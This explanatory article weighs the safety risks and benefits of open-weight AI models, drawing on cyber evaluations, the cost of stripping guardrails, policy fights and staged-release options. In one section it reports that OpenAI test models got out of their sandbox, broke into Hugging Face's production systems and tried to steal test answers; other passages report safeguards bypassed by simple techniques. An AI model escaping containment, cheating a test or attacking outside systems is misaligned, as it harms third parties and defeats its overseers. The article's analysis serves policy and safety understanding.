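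Even if open weights were well funded, outsiders would depend on the developer in a way that Linux users don't. When a programmer fixes a fault in Linux, the fix can go into the next version for everyone. Someone who fine-tunes Kimi to improve it has made a separate model, while Moonshot trains the next Kimi on data that nobody else has. Outsiders can publish techniques for Moonshot to adopt, but they can't build the next version themselves. Lambert therefore thinks a model that is open source in the strict sense is a closer equivalent of Linux. Olmo Hybrid, which Ai2 trained on Lambda's machines, comes close to that standard, but Kimi K3 has 400 times as many parameters.

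## Do open weights make AI safer or easier to misuse?

Published weights help both people who defend computer systems and people who attack them. Supporters of open models think defenders gain more, and the July 2026 letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, quoted here from Nvidia's copy, gives three reasons. It argues that outsiders can examine open models, "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". It also argues that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". It warns that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure", because someone could breach or misuse those models, or they could fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

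Balaban is not known to have made any of these arguments, though Lambda later signed the letter.

### Can outsiders fix a model?

The idea that outsiders make a technology safer comes from open-source software. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) repeat the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Someone who finds a bug in Linux can usually point to the faulty lines, rewrite them and check that the fix works.

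Outsiders do find flaws in open models, but finding a flaw doesn't reveal its cause. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, accept that researchers everywhere can probe an open model for harmful or biased answers, whereas the maker of a closed model decides who gets to look. As an example of a flaw whose cause is unclear, they cite some language models' overuse of the word "delve", which may come from Nigerian English in the training data. Without the data, outsiders can only guess. Nobody can fix such a flaw by deleting a line of code, because the weights are billions of numbers that researchers still struggle to interpret.

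It is even harder to get people who would misuse a model to install a fix. Nobody can force a fix on Linux users either, but most of them install it because the bug puts their own computers at risk. A model that helps with hacking mainly endangers other people. Someone who wants to misuse it has good reason to keep the old copy, or to download the safer version and fine-tune the safeguards away. In 2024, Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing a model's guardrails at less than $200.

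Lambert and Xu say one safety benefit of open weights is that engineers can tune out unwanted behaviour such as censorship. But fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal to write malware as well as its refusal to discuss Chinese politics, because the model learned both in training.

AI has also made it riskier for open-source projects to publish their fixes. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August, could use those fixes to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent Firefox releases with only $1,000 of computing. Once a victim loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. Publishing a fix still lets volunteers check it, but Mozilla now has a strong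 reason to ship fixes faster.

### The case against release

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the critics' case early and carefully in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought open release had so far done much more good than harm, but argued that the risks could outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models likely to arrive soon. They reasoned that anyone could remove the safeguards or train the model in dangerous skills, and the developer couldn't take the release back.

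The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, makes much the same argument with more recent evidence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users and strengthen weak safeguards.

Biological weapons are the most frightening possible misuse of open weights. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous someone else could make it. They trained one version to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and another at hacking contests. Both did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level OpenAI classes as high risk in either field. gpt-oss might have let people do slightly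 more in biology than other open models did.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but the test was hard because it assumed that attackers would modify the model, not just use it as released. The result is more than a year old and can't be assumed to hold for the much stronger open models of 2026. The hacking results below can't be used to judge those models' risks in other fields, because AISI warns against generalizing from them in that way.

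The evidence on hacking is newer and more worrying. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 can build complete, working attacks on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but they failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic, which sells Claude, published the paper. The comparison also matters less than it seems to, because fine-tuning could have removed stronger safeguards too.

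Other testers have found GLM-5.3 capable too. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. But Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of half a year earlier.

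### How much does a release add?

A dangerous ability is a reason to withhold a model only if people can't easily get that ability elsewhere, so the dispute is about marginal risk. AISI's tests provide one example.

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was next, succeeding in 2 of 10.

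Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models trail by Epoch AI's average of four months, an open model should have finished The Last Ones by about 7 August. Kimi K3 was slightly early. Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July and scheduled the weights for release by 27 July. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 jointly with AISI, and CAISI (2026) reports that K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts.

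K3 hadn't fully caught up with Mythos Preview, though. With only ten attempts each, the difference between one success and three could be luck, so average progress is a better guide. K3 completed 17 steps on average and Mythos Preview 22. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, had managed 16, which puts K3 about five months behind. K3 did much worse on another test, in which CAISI and AISI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome and asked them to build attacks. The best closed models reached the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target, in 20 cases on average, while K3 didn't reach it in any.

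K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for hacking, which had reached step 11. It added no new ability compared with closed models, since four already on the market had finished the network attack. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do, while K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. K3 therefore gave attackers help that a closed lab would have tried to block.

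A success rate of one in ten is also less comforting when attempts are cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks cost $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far. Even with Opus, ten attempts would cost $850. But against a real company, nine failures might well set off an alarm. The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, and its designers deliberately left a way in. K3's result means it can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

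Judging each release against the one before also has a flaw, because small increases in risk add up. GLM-5.2 came out in June, K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. If every developer shows that its model is only a little more dangerous than the last, every release looks acceptable, but within a year anyone can download a model that nobody would have approved as a single jump from the first.

Closed models have since become more capable. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models compromised a network with stronger security and no planted way in, and did so in every completed run. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one should be able to do the same by the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that the past lag doesn't show whether open models will repeat the biggest recent jumps, but K3 has already repeated part of one. A company with a badly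 secured network would be unwise to count on having longer.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 two closed OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, with some safeguards disabled to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI, the models began getting out on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. The research model was responsible for most of the attack. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) explains that the models were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the answers.

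OpenAI was slow to realise what had happened. In late June, its staff investigated an alert about odd activity during an earlier run of the same test and decided the run could continue. On 19 July, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity that led it to discover the break-in. Hugging Face had published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days earlier, describing an attack by an AI system it couldn't identify.

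This is strong evidence that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders can't see, but much weaker evidence that publishing weights would help. A developer of open models could make the same mistake while testing a model before release, and then publish that model. Because these models ran on OpenAI's own machines, OpenAI could contain them and reconstruct what they had done. Artzi also sees value in having a liable party. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million, in what looked to Artzi like a gift to its platform. A company attacked by somebody's private copy of GLM-5.3 might never find out who was responsible.

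The break-in is better evidence for the claim that defenders need open models. Hugging Face staff first tried to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. None of the credentials mentioned in the log left the company.

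But GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models on hacking, so it did not have the "comparable capabilities" the letter calls for. Hugging Face was using it to investigate one of OpenAI's strongest models, and it was good enough to read the log. Hugging Face mostly needed a capable model that it could use without anyone's permission, and open models can meet that requirement more easily than the one in the letter.

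Closed labs can also approve defenders in advance. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. An open release can't give defenders that head start, because everyone gets the weights at once. On the other hand, ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* points out that only a few hundred organisations have access to the American models most capable of hacking, and that whoever chooses those organisations can't anticipate who will be attacked next. Hugging Face said its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to have a model of their own vetted and ready before an attack.

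### From SB 1047 to Kimi K3

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Supporters of open models objected that developers couldn't shut down copies that other people had downloaded. Before passing the bill, legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled, but many still feared liability for what other people did with the rest. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

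The federal government has relied more on cooperation. An executive order in June 2026 provided for a voluntary review of developers' AI models. Lambert and Xu saw the order and other moves in Washington that month as a possible first step towards rules restricting or banning open models, whether or not anyone intended that.

After Moonshot launched K3, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that open-weight models are effectively "ungovernable" and was surprised that China allowed the release of such good ones. Dellinger (2026), in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*, suspects that Ball was really worried about OpenAI's revenue, since Ball also complained that open models discourage investment in AI and would lead to the state providing it. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, replied that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate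 their competition. Dellinger thinks Sacks's real aim is to stop regulation of any kind.

Ball's motives don't determine whether he is right. He was also more moderate about K3 than the word "ungovernable" suggests, saying he might be fine with open models that posed this level of marginal risk. K3 tested well behind the best closed models, which gives his view some support.

He is also right that no government can control a model on a private computer. But K3 needs about eighteen H100s, so most people who want to use it, including most criminals, will have to rent the hardware or go through a company that hosts the model. Both kinds of company can refuse customers, and hosts can also watch for misuse. Watching for misuse would be harder for GPU clouds such as Lambda, because they would have to look into what their customers were running. These controls would not cover smaller models.

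Dellinger, citing Axios, reports that the Trump administration considered an executive order making American companies responsible for the risks of hosting Chinese models. It also considered putting Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would have amounted to a ban. It did neither, and by September Amazon was selling access to K3. A ban would have stopped law-abiding companies from using the model, so Hugging Face would have had to look elsewhere for help with its log. Anyone willing to break the law could still have used copies of it.

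### Between a ban and free release

Governments could instead require testing before release. The tests by Wallace and colleagues are a good model because they covered changes outsiders might make to the weights. CAISI published its assessment of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights were due, so Moonshot could still have withheld them if the results had been alarming. But nobody could have forced Moonshot to do so. An American law wouldn't bind the company either, though it could require American hosts to wait for the results.

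A developer can also stage access by offering a model as a service first and publishing the weights later. Seger and colleagues suggested this kind of gradual release in 2023, along with special access for researchers. Moonshot planned a gap of just 11 days. A gap of several months would let defenders use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had private copies, but a competitor might release something better in the meantime.

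Developers are also looking for safeguards that, unlike teaching a model to refuse, resist removal. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for fine-tuning to bring back. This is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model can do without detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous but can't program well without learning much of what a hacker knows. Delay is more useful against hacking, because programmers can repair software in a few months but nobody can do the same for the human immune system. AISI thinks that no current method guarantees safety but that several together could reduce the risk meaningfully.
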